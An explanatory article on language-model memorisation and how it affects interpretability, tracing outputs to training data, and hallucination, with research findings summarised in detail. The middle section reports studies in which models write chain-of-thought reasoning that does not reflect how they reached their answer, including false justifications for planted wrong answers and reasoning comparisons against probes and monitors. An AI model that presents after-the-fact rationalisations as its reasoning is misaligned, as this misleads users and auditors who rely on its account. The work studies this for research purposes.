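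### Is a damaged model harder to explain?

A model that has lost an ability isn't necessarily harder to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues compared the damaged models to smaller ones, and smaller models are often easier to explain. They did not test whether researchers could still predict what the damaged models would do.

In one two-layer model, researchers suspected that a simpler kind of head had replaced the induction head. The simpler head uses skip-trigrams, which are rules about particular tokens, such as making "ter" more likely when the current token is "Pot" and both "Pot" and "ter" appeared earlier. A model needs a separate skip-trigram rule for every pair of tokens, while a single induction rule covers all pairs. If the replacement happened, it made the model harder to describe compactly, even though each rule is easy to read.

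*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons not to equate ability with interpretability. Neurons (the small computing units inside a network) that respond to only one class of output once looked like a promising way to explain networks, but later work found that they harm performance. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorised it in their weights. A researcher who expected an induction head to be doing the task would then have the wrong explanation, even though the model was working normally.

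Later evidence supports the general finding about repetition more clearly than the finding about induction heads. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which describes the Anthropic study as its closest predecessor, also found that repeated documents harm a model. It kept its test documents out of the training data, so contamination does not affect its results. It attributes the harm to a distorted training distribution, in which some text has far more influence than it should.

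Other research links repetition in training data to the emergence of induction heads. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) cites several such studies, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites one in which repetition made new abilities appear sooner. The apparent conflict may depend partly on where the repetition occurs. When a sentence appears twice in the same passage, the model can predict the second copy by looking back at the first, which rewards induction. If the copies are far apart in the training data, the model cannot look back and has to rely on its weights. Neither paper reproduces the Anthropic experiment, since *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* uses repetition within a passage to train recall, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* adjusts the training loss to discourage repeated sequences and thereby induction.

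The existing Pythia models would make an imperfect replication, even though their developers trained one set on a large text collection and another on a version with near-duplicates removed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the second collection has only about 207 billion tokens. Both sets of models trained on about 300 billion, so the models meant to see less repetition went through their data about 1.45 times. If the two sets showed no difference, that result would also be hard to interpret, because the duplicates in the first collection may fall outside the range where repetition does most harm.

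A small experiment in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) comes closer to showing that memorisation destroys a readable structure. It used an invented language with 250 tokens in five groups. A token from group M was always followed by one from group N, and a token from P by one from Q. The training data left out some pairs and contained the others only once each, so a model that had learned only individual pairs would fail on the new ones.

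The model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions. Wang and colleagues tested artificial tokens at points on the line between the centre of the M tokens and the centre of the P tokens. Early in training, the model predicted N for points near M's centre and Q for points near P's centre, with a smooth change in between. At that stage, a researcher could describe the model briefly by saying that anything in M's region behaves like an M token.

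In the largest of their three models, this pattern formed within 300 training steps, weakened by step 76,000 and was gone by step 500,000. The model then no longer favoured N even at the centre of M's region, although it still gave N a fairly high probability after real M tokens. The medium-sized model lost part of the pattern over the same number of steps. The smallest kept it, but they trained it for only 5,000 steps.

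This loss is closer to a loss of interpretability than a fall in copying is, because a short explanation that had been correct became wrong. But the explanation failed at points where no real token lies, so the failure matters less to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour on real text. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of memorisation from those of long training. Wang and colleagues measured memorisation in a second experiment, with a different invented language and different model sizes, so they did not measure both memorisation and the pattern in the same models.

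In that second experiment, a model that knew the grammar perfectly but remembered no particular sentence would save 14.51 bits per sentence compared with random guessing. Any further saving on training sentences must come from memorisation. All three models first approached this value on both training and held-out sentences. The two larger models then exceeded it on training sentences and got worse on held-out ones. Morris and colleagues found a different order, in which models memorised until they reached capacity and then learned general patterns. However, they compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through a very long training run on one dataset.

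### Storing examples instead of features

Memorised material might also have its own structure that researchers miss because they are looking for general features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its internal space, an arrangement called superposition. The directions overlap, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. Using a whole neuron for each memorised passage would be wasteful. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that such passages suit superposition very well because a model needs only one of them at a time.

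They studied this with tiny networks that compressed a list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then tried to reconstruct the list:

hidden = W × input

output = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 10,000 numbers stands for a feature and is zero 99.9 per cent of the time.

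Henighan and colleagues found that a network trained on few examples stored the examples themselves. It represented each example with two numbers, and when these were plotted as points on a plane, they formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. Plotting the 10,000 features instead produced a confusing scatter. With many training examples, the network stored features, placing five of them at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest. At intermediate training set sizes, neither kind of plot was clean, and error on new data peaked.

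They used a score to follow the change from examples to features. For a training example with hidden code h,

dimensionality = (length of h)² ÷ sum over all examples j of (length of hⱼ along the direction of h)²

If five codes of length 1 form a pentagon, the squared lengths of their projections onto any one code add up to 2.5, so each example has a dimensionality of 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4, an equal share of the two dimensions. A similar score for features stayed low while the network stored examples, then rose for the five chosen features when it switched to storing features instead.

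Two outside researchers repeated the work. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but his networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples rather than the original 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. He also found that networks learned general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data, although this threshold was less exact for networks with more hidden dimensions. Marius Hobbhahn found similar results with a tenth as many features.

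When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened to the induction head on a larger scale, but in Jermyn's tiny network the displacement is directly visible.

A network that memorises can therefore have a simple structure and still look complicated to someone who describes it in the wrong terms. But the simple description requires access to the training data, which outsiders often lack. It also needs an entry for every stored example, so it is short for five examples but would run to a million entries for a language model that stored a million passages in this way. Henighan and colleagues chose their set-up to make the effect as strong as possible, and they leave open whether it occurs in real models.

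### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A long list of special cases isn't always a sign of memorisation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the mechanism four language models use to answer simple sums such as 226 − 68. To find the important components, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different sum, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. By their measure, the components they identified in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance.

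The researchers found that only about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 3,200 for each operation, were needed to produce the answers. Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different properties, such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron computes the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

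Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 per cent of the neurons to a type of rule that people can understand. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other sums. Each answer depends on several rules, so accuracy did not drop to zero.

Their abstract says that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation, but their conclusion describes the mechanism as a combination of many memorised rules. A rule that covers every result between 150 and 180 isn't specific to any training example, so it is a general pattern rather than memorisation. Yet the mechanism has no short description. Its 3,200 rules are far more compact than a table of the about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that total at most 1,000, but much longer than the method children learn at school.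 The models may also have had little chance to learn that method, because it works on separate digits and they treat each number up to a certain limit as a single token.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia 6.9B through its training, starting from the earliest checkpoint at which it did arithmetic well. The rules built up gradually and seemed to be the main mechanism throughout, rather than replacing an earlier, simpler algorithm. In this case, memorisation would be the wrong explanation for finding thousands of narrow parts in the model.

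### Searching for the weights that store a passage

If each memorised passage had its own small set of weights, researchers could list those weights and study the rest of the model separately. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested this idea with pairs of Pythia models. Both models in a pair continued training from the same checkpoint on nearly the same data, but one was also trained on new passages at regular intervals, so any difference between the two should come from those passages.

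Researchers gave a model the start of a passage it had memorised, then replaced its internal activity, one place at a time, with activity from unrelated text. Many later tokens did not depend on the start of the passage, whereas all of them should have if it triggered a complete stored copy. Some depended on grammar instead; for example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket. This suggests that the model stores part of a passage and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. However, replacing activity in one place at a time can miss information that the model holds in two places at once.

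A further experiment tested how much of the machinery for reciting a passage comes from general language learning. Huang and colleagues ran the same opening through both models and copied internal activity from the model that had memorised the passage into the one that hadn't. When they copied a layer's output, the second model received the result of the first model's calculation. When they copied only the layer's input, the second model had to do that calculation with its own weights. They calculated:

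share reproduced = (success with input copied − baseline) ÷ (success with output copied − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate when the researchers copied neither the component's input nor its output, but still copied the activity that bypasses the component. Suppose the second model produces the memorised token 10 per cent of the time at baseline, 34 per cent with the input copied and 50 per cent with the output copied. Copying the input raises the rate by 24 percentage points and copying the output raises it by 40, so the share reproduced is 60 per cent. A high share means that weights never trained on the passage can reproduce most of the component's effect.

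The share was above 50 per cent for most components but around 30 per cent for a few in the early layers, which probably store some of the passage-specific information. Huang and colleagues left out of the calculation about a quarter of the memorised tokens, which the second model had predicted without any help. They conclude that verbatim memorisation is closely tied to general language ability.

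The experiment is strong evidence against a separate compartment for each passage, but the exact shares are less informative. The two models had nearly the same training, so their layers would have been similar wherever the passage was stored. The model was also small, at 160 million parameters. Copying activity at a single layer could make the second model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four.

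Attempts to remove memorised passages also suggest that they are hard to isolate. Huang and colleagues tested three published removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages with 50-token continuations. Changing a prompt often stops recitation, but they tried about 1,000 variants for each passage and recorded the longest match. One method trains the model away from the passage. After it was applied, the longest match averaged 19 tokens with the original prompt and 35 with prompts that started or ended at a different point. For this method and another that retrains only selected weights, the share of passages still recoverable in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent when they used the variants. Removing neurons worked better, with matches of 4 tokens on the original prompts and 14 on the shifted ones, but the model often produced repetitive text instead.

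These results suggest that the list of special cases may need fewer details than one would expect from the number of recited passages, because general mechanisms supply part of each passage. But they also mean that a researcher cannot simply set the memorised material aside and explain what remains. This may be even harder in better models, since Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints, which predict new text better, also memorised longer sequences.

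Chen and colleagues (2026), whose noise experiment suggested that recitation depends on sensitive pathways, also found some attention heads that matter especially for recitation. They disabled heads one at a time and measured how far the output departed from the memorised text. Much the same heads mattered for different passages within each kind of text, such as code or prose, and a small group mattered for most kinds. The positions of these heads were similar within a model family but differed between families, so knowing where they are in Pythia would be of little help in finding them in OLMo.

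These findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because a head can be necessary for recitation without storing the text. It may only carry information from the prompt to the layers that use it, and it may do the same for ordinary text. Chen and colleagues describe a high importance score as a sign that a head matters, but their printed formula gives the highest score when disabling the head leaves the output unchanged. This may be only a printing error.

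Researchers may still be able to separate memorised material without finding particular neurons or heads. For example, they could use loss curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights are moved in a given direction.

### Reducing memorisation directly

None of these studies changed memorisation alone and then measured how well people could explain the resulting models, though Wang and colleagues came closest.

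In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could supply half of such an experiment. For image classifiers, they gave each training image an extra random label and added a small component to predict this label from the network's internal activity. Random labels follow no pattern, so the component can succeed only if the network has kept details that identify individual images. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever the component succeeded.

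Without the penalty, the component eventually predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels for ImageNet. A strong enough penalty reduced its success to chance. At the best setting, accuracy on new images rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5 per cent, but for a different network trained on CIFAR-100, even a small penalty reduced accuracy. Separate components attached at different depths had almost no success after the first layer and much more in later ones. In these networks, the information that identifies individual images therefore becomes easier to use in later layers.

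Becker and colleagues judged the penalty by its effect on accuracy. Testing whether it makes networks easier to interpret would require training otherwise identical networks with and without it, then comparing how many components an explanation of each network needs to predict its behaviour equally well.

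## Can an explanation be trusted when the answer was memorised?

Few users or auditors can examine a model's neurons, so they are more likely to read its chain of thought or search for the training data behind an output. A model that recalls a memorised answer may write reasoning that played no part in producing it, but a recited passage may be easy to trace to its source.

### Reasoning written to fit an answer

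Suppose a user asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer, 5,050, appears in many textbooks, so it may be the model's most probable answer before it writes any working. The model can still write that the numbers form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101. This is a good proof, but if the model would have answered 5,050 whatever it wrote first, the proof does not describe how it got the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning does little harm while the recalled answer is right. But if the user asks about the numbers from 1 to 99 and the model still recalls 5,050, it may change the working to reach that wrong answer.

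Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested this by planting false memories. They fine-tuned a model to associate multiple-choice questions it already answered correctly with particular wrong answers. When the model then reasoned as usual, its chain of thought sometimes argued for the planted answer and ended by giving it. Since the planted answers were wrong, each of those arguments must have contained a false premise or a faulty step.

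In another test, Wang and colleagues also inserted a misleading hint into the reasoning, pointing to a different wrong answer. R1-Llama-8B, a model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, gave the planted answer 38.1 per cent of the time and the hinted one 37.8 per cent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, these rates fell to 26.2 and 25.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues worry that such training can also reward a model for recalling an answer and inventing the reasoning. They therefore added a step that trained the model to forget stored answers, which lowered the rates further, to 23.4 and 19.7 per cent.

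They also report that models trained on another model's reasoning justified planted answers more often than models trained by reinforcement learning. That comparison is shaky because they put Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in the reinforcement learning group, and Qwen's developers trained both mainly to imitate larger models.

The planted answers are good evidence that a stored answer can cause a model to write a false justification. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the fine-tuning repeated each question eight times and taught the model to answer it without any working. Even then, the model did not always give the stored answer. In some cases that answer started as the more probable one and became less probable with each step of reasoning.

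### Answers that researchers can read early

Researchers can look for the same thing without planting anything by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to five small models at the last token before the reasoning began. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5.

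The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, were as follows.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Social judgements | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. One would expect this if the model works out its answer there as it writes. But on the sports questions, the reasoning still affected the answer despite an early signal of what it would be. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots on sports questions that Gemma 2 9B had got right, the model changed its answer 52 per cent of the time.

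Cox and colleagues also strengthened the signal the probe had found, which often reversed the model's answer. In one example, the model then wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported its new answer. This resembles the false justifications for planted answers. However, they made this change at every token, including the answer itself, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. They had little success changing the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

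In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. They tested the models on MMLU, which they describe as mainly a test of recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

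On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor became more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while for GPT-OSS the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. They found the same pattern when they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, so the pattern doesn't depend on how they trained the probe.

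In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent from start to finish. One of these questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, so a reader would have thought it was undecided, but the probe's confidence hardly moved.

The probe's early confidence can be wrong, and in those cases the later reasoning matters. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was correct only for Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer. Someone who dismissed all reasoning after the probe became confident would have missed this correction.

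None of these experiments tested whether the models had trained on the questions, so an early answer is not necessarily memorised. A model can judge that a medieval knight with a telephone is an anachronism without having seen that sentence before. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible", which would be consistent with such a judgement. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond questions also differ in difficulty, so the contrast between them may reflect how much work an answer takes, whether or not the model has memorised it.

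A model can also need to reason before it produces a memorised answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. A model asked about the rock band Oasis might fail to name a Manchester club at first, then recall it after writing down facts about the band's early years. In that case the reasoning contributed to the answer, even though the answer came from memory.

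A probe can show that an answer came before the reasoning only if researchers apply it before the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than a classifier that read only the text, with scores of up to 0.68 against 0.63. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but by then the model had written its explanation, and the probe may have picked up the answer from that text.

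### Recall in the middle of the reasoning

A model may solve one problem by recall and the next by a general method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then changed one statement in each puzzle so that the solution changed. They calculated:

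memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) ÷ all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.5. The models scored about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Yet as they memorised more training puzzles, they got better at solving new ones. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new ones, up from almost none.

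Xie and colleagues' score, like the sensitivity score of Djiré and colleagues, is built from failures on altered inputs, so it can't show what caused them. A more useful result for judging explanations is that GPT-4o-mini became more accurate on new puzzles after training on worked solutions whose steps were in random order, though it improved less than with correct solutions. A model can therefore learn to give better answers from incoherent reasoning. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the steps the model wrote after this training affected its answers.

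Recall can also enter a single step, when the model completes a familiar phrase instead of working out what comes next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM to detect this. For each token in the reasoning, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and counted how often each one followed the same preceding words in a large collection of training text. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

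rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If there were only four candidates, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 by probability and 1, 2, 4, 3 by frequency, the squared differences in rank would add up to 2, and the correlation would be 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. STIM calculates two further scores in a similar way, from how often the candidates occur near important words in the question or in earlier parts of the answer.

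In one case, OLMo 2 13B had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote that it appeared 5 times. The "5" scored 0.81 for the words just before it and 0.03 for the question. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting.

The STIM paper's abstract attributes up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens to local memorisation. The figure comes from ordinary mathematics problems, where the local score was the highest of STIM's three scores for 67.3 per cent of wrong tokens. But one score has to be the highest even when all three are low, so the figure does not mean that memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors. The paper's test of whether STIM can find errors is more informative. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was a wrong one 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for a token chosen at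 random. STIM is therefore useful for deciding where to look for errors, though the token it scores highest is usually not a wrong one.

Correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones on familiar versions of the tasks, but lower on unusual versions. The scores don't measure memorisation of particular examples, because a phrase that is common in the training text appears in many documents. The counts are also approximate, because they come from Dolma 1.7, a collection that OLMo's developers assembled for an earlier model.

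For someone reading the reasoning, an error of this kind is less of a problem than a justification written after the fact. If the model writes a wrong number and then uses it, the text is a faithful record of a bad calculation, and a careful reader can find the mistake. Li and colleagues also give an example in which reasoning changed the answers, so it can't have been merely a justification for what the model would have said anyway. OLMo 2 got 87.5 per cent of well-known book titles right when it capitalised them directly, but only 26.7 per cent when it reasoned first.

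### Matching an output to its source

An auditor can also ignore the model's own explanation and search its training data. If the model reproduces a passage that appears in only one document, that document is the source. An answer based on a general pattern may depend slightly on millions of documents, and listing them would explain very little. This is the best argument for the view, in the survey by Li and colleagues (not the group that developed STIM), that memorisation makes decisions easier to trace.

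The simplest method looks for exact matches between a model's output and its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It uses an index of the training text to find the longest stretches of an output that occur there word for word. It then keeps the longer and more distinctive matches and shows the user the documents that contain them.

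Suppose a model writes that a lighthouse keeper "logged 41 storms in the winter of 1887". The words "in the winter of" might occur in a million documents, so matching them doesn't help find the source. If the whole phrase occurs only in one local history, the model very probably got it from there, or from a text that quotes it.

Matches of intermediate length can mislead, because the model may have predicted the text without having memorised it. In the Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues, this was a real risk with 10 tokens but a small one with 50. An exact search can also miss the source if the model paraphrased it or translated it from another language. And a match doesn't make the statement true, since the local history may give the wrong number of storms.

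### Estimating influence

Other methods ask which training examples changed the output, whether or not they share any wording with it. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For a given test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a simple formula:

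predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images included

The weight of a training image estimates how much including it helps or hurts the network's prediction on the test image. In an invented example, the test image is a photograph of a cat and the constant is −0.2. Another photograph of the same cat has a weight of 0.9, one of a similar cat has 0.4, and one of a dog that looks like the cat has −0.3. With all three in the training set, the predicted margin is 0.8 and the network gets the test image right. Without the two cat photographs, the predicted margin is −0.5 and the network gets it wrong.

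The predicted average margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual ones on new random halves of the data. For about half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the classifier wrong by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4 per cent of the set. The largest weights often belonged to near-duplicates of the test image, which supports the idea that an answer is easiest to trace when it depends on a few very similar examples. However, the weights describe the average network trained in this way, so they may not explain a particular network's mistake.

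Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so 300,000 of them needed about 59 days of processor time. For large language models, researchers turn to influence functions instead. These use the gradients of a single trained model, which indicate how its error on an example would change if its weights moved slightly:

influence ≈ −(gradient for the output) × (inverse of the curvature) × (gradient for the training example)

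If the two gradients point in the same direction, giving the training example more weight would reduce the model's error on the output, so the method counts the example as supporting it. The curvature describes how the slope of the training error changes near the final weights. In their survey, Li and colleagues attribute part of the method's inaccuracy in deep networks to the difficulty of estimating this curvature.

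In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared the output's theme but little of its wording, so a search for exact matches would not have found them.

Influence, like counterfactual memorisation, misses text that is repeated many times. Each copy of a much-repeated poem has little influence by itself, so an auditor who relied only on influence might conclude that the poem had no clear source. An exact search would find all the copies but would not show which ones mattered.

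### When the two effects conflict

Whether memorisation makes explanations better or worse overall depends on how many sources the answer has. When a model has memorised an answer from one or two documents, its written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards, but an auditor with access to the training data has a good chance of finding the source. When thousands of documents contain the answer, such as 5,050 for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, the risk of unfaithful reasoning is the same, and tracing the answer produces a list of documents too long to be much help.

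The evidence for these two effects is uneven. The experiments with planted answers show that memorised answers can cause false justifications, at least after heavy fine-tuning. The claim that memorisation makes outputs easier to trace to training data rests mainly on the argument that rare text is easier to match to its source, and on experiments with image classifiers. Most users of commercial models can't search the training data, so they have to rely on the model's written reasoning, which memorisation is more likely to make misleading than it is a traced source.

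## Is some memorisation needed for correct answers?

A model that hasn't memorised someone's birthday can only guess it, because no rule connects the date to anything else the model has learned. For facts like this, memorisation should make a model more reliable, even though the model may invent an explanation of how it knows them. A theorem about rare facts supports this view, as does an experiment in which researchers suppressed a language model's memorised text and then tested which other abilities it lost.

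### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts, which a learner has to observe, from systematic facts, which follow from a rule. The sum 226 + 68 is a systematic fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example of an arbitrary fact.

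Their result concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training to behave as assistants. If such a model is calibrated, it will get arbitrary facts wrong at least about as often as facts of that kind appear only once in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They define:

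singleton rate = questions that appear with an answer exactly once ÷ number of training examples

One-off facts matter because they can be used to estimate how much a sample has missed, by a method Alan Turing devised. Suppose a clerk has registered 100 visitors, and 20 have a surname that nobody else on the list has. The chance that the next visitor has a surname not yet on the list is about 20 per cent.

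The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20 per cent of future questions will then be about people whose birthday is not in the training data. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each of these correctly, so it will get about 20 per cent of all the questions wrong, even if it has memorised all the training data.

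The theorem adds some corrections. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, w is 364, and a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18 per cent. With only a million statements, this lower bound would drop to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can achieve an error rate very close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly the best possible for large N.

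Memorisation can prevent errors on rare facts in the model's training data, but not these unavoidable errors, which concern facts absent from it. Turing's method estimates the share of future questions about people who appeared exactly once as twice the number of people who appeared exactly twice, divided by N. If 5 million people appeared twice, that share is 10 per cent. A model that did not memorise any birthday that appeared only once would therefore get about 30 per cent of questions wrong instead of 20. Feldman similarly argues that good classifiers must memorise one-off examples.

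The result assumes, among other things, that the correct answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible answers, whatever the answers to other questions. Many real facts are less arbitrary. For example, a person's name may suggest where they were born. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala also allow a weaker condition, in which some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor.

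The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But if users mostly ask about famous people, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate. The theorem also does not explain errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

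### What abstaining changes

A model can avoid all these errors by outputting "I don't know" whenever it has no stored answer. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is only the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/w and how often those same answers appear in the training text. If the text always states a date, a model that abstains on 20 per cent of birthdays has a δ of about 0.2, and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero. The model could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, with its stated confidence matching its accuracy.

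Standard training discourages this behaviour in a base model because it rewards the model for imitating its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is above zero, the model could reduce its training loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make them.

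Further training can teach a model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that guesses a birthday would lose almost 9 points on average, while a model that abstains would lose none.

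Other researchers have tried to reduce false answers through training. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training a model to check its own answers, after which it gave fewer false ones while still answering almost as many questions. The method in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately miscalibrates a model by concentrating probability on facts it has learned well, which also reduced false statements.

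Abstaining makes a model more trustworthy, but it does not help a user who needs to know someone's birthday. To help that user, the date must be in the model's weights or in a document the model can consult.

### Finding the weights used for recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tested what the language model OLMo-2 7B loses when it can no longer recite memorised text.

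The method relies on loss curvature. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the relevant weights stops the model reciting the passage and sharply raises its error. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature looks low when researchers average over many passages.

Suppose direction A matters for only one memorised passage in 1,000 passages. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, which gives an average of 0.1. Direction B helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 for every passage, so its average is also 2. A is much sharper than B for the memorised passage but 20 times flatter on average. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove A and keep B.

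Calculating the exact curvature for billions of weights would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and, for each weight matrix, recorded the inputs and the gradients at the outputs. They then found the main directions in which the inputs vary and the main directions in which the gradients vary. Each pairing of an input direction with a gradient direction defines one component of the matrix, and

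curvature of a component = strength of its input direction × strength of its gradient direction

The edit kept the components with the highest curvature until they made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. If a matrix had input directions of strength 3 and 1 and gradient directions of strength 4 and 1, its components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first has 12/20 of the total, or 60 per cent, so the edit would keep only that one.

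Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of three late layers. Their curvature calculation does not require a list of memorised passages, but they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

The researchers compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, is given a list of passages to forget and learns from it which weights to switch off. The singular-value edit removes the weakest components of a matrix without using any data. For testing, the researchers chose passages from the training data that the model could recite, along with historical quotations that none of the methods had used.

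| | Unedited | Curvature edit | Singular-value edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly (%) | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Quotations recited exactly (%) | 99.9 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 60.0 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

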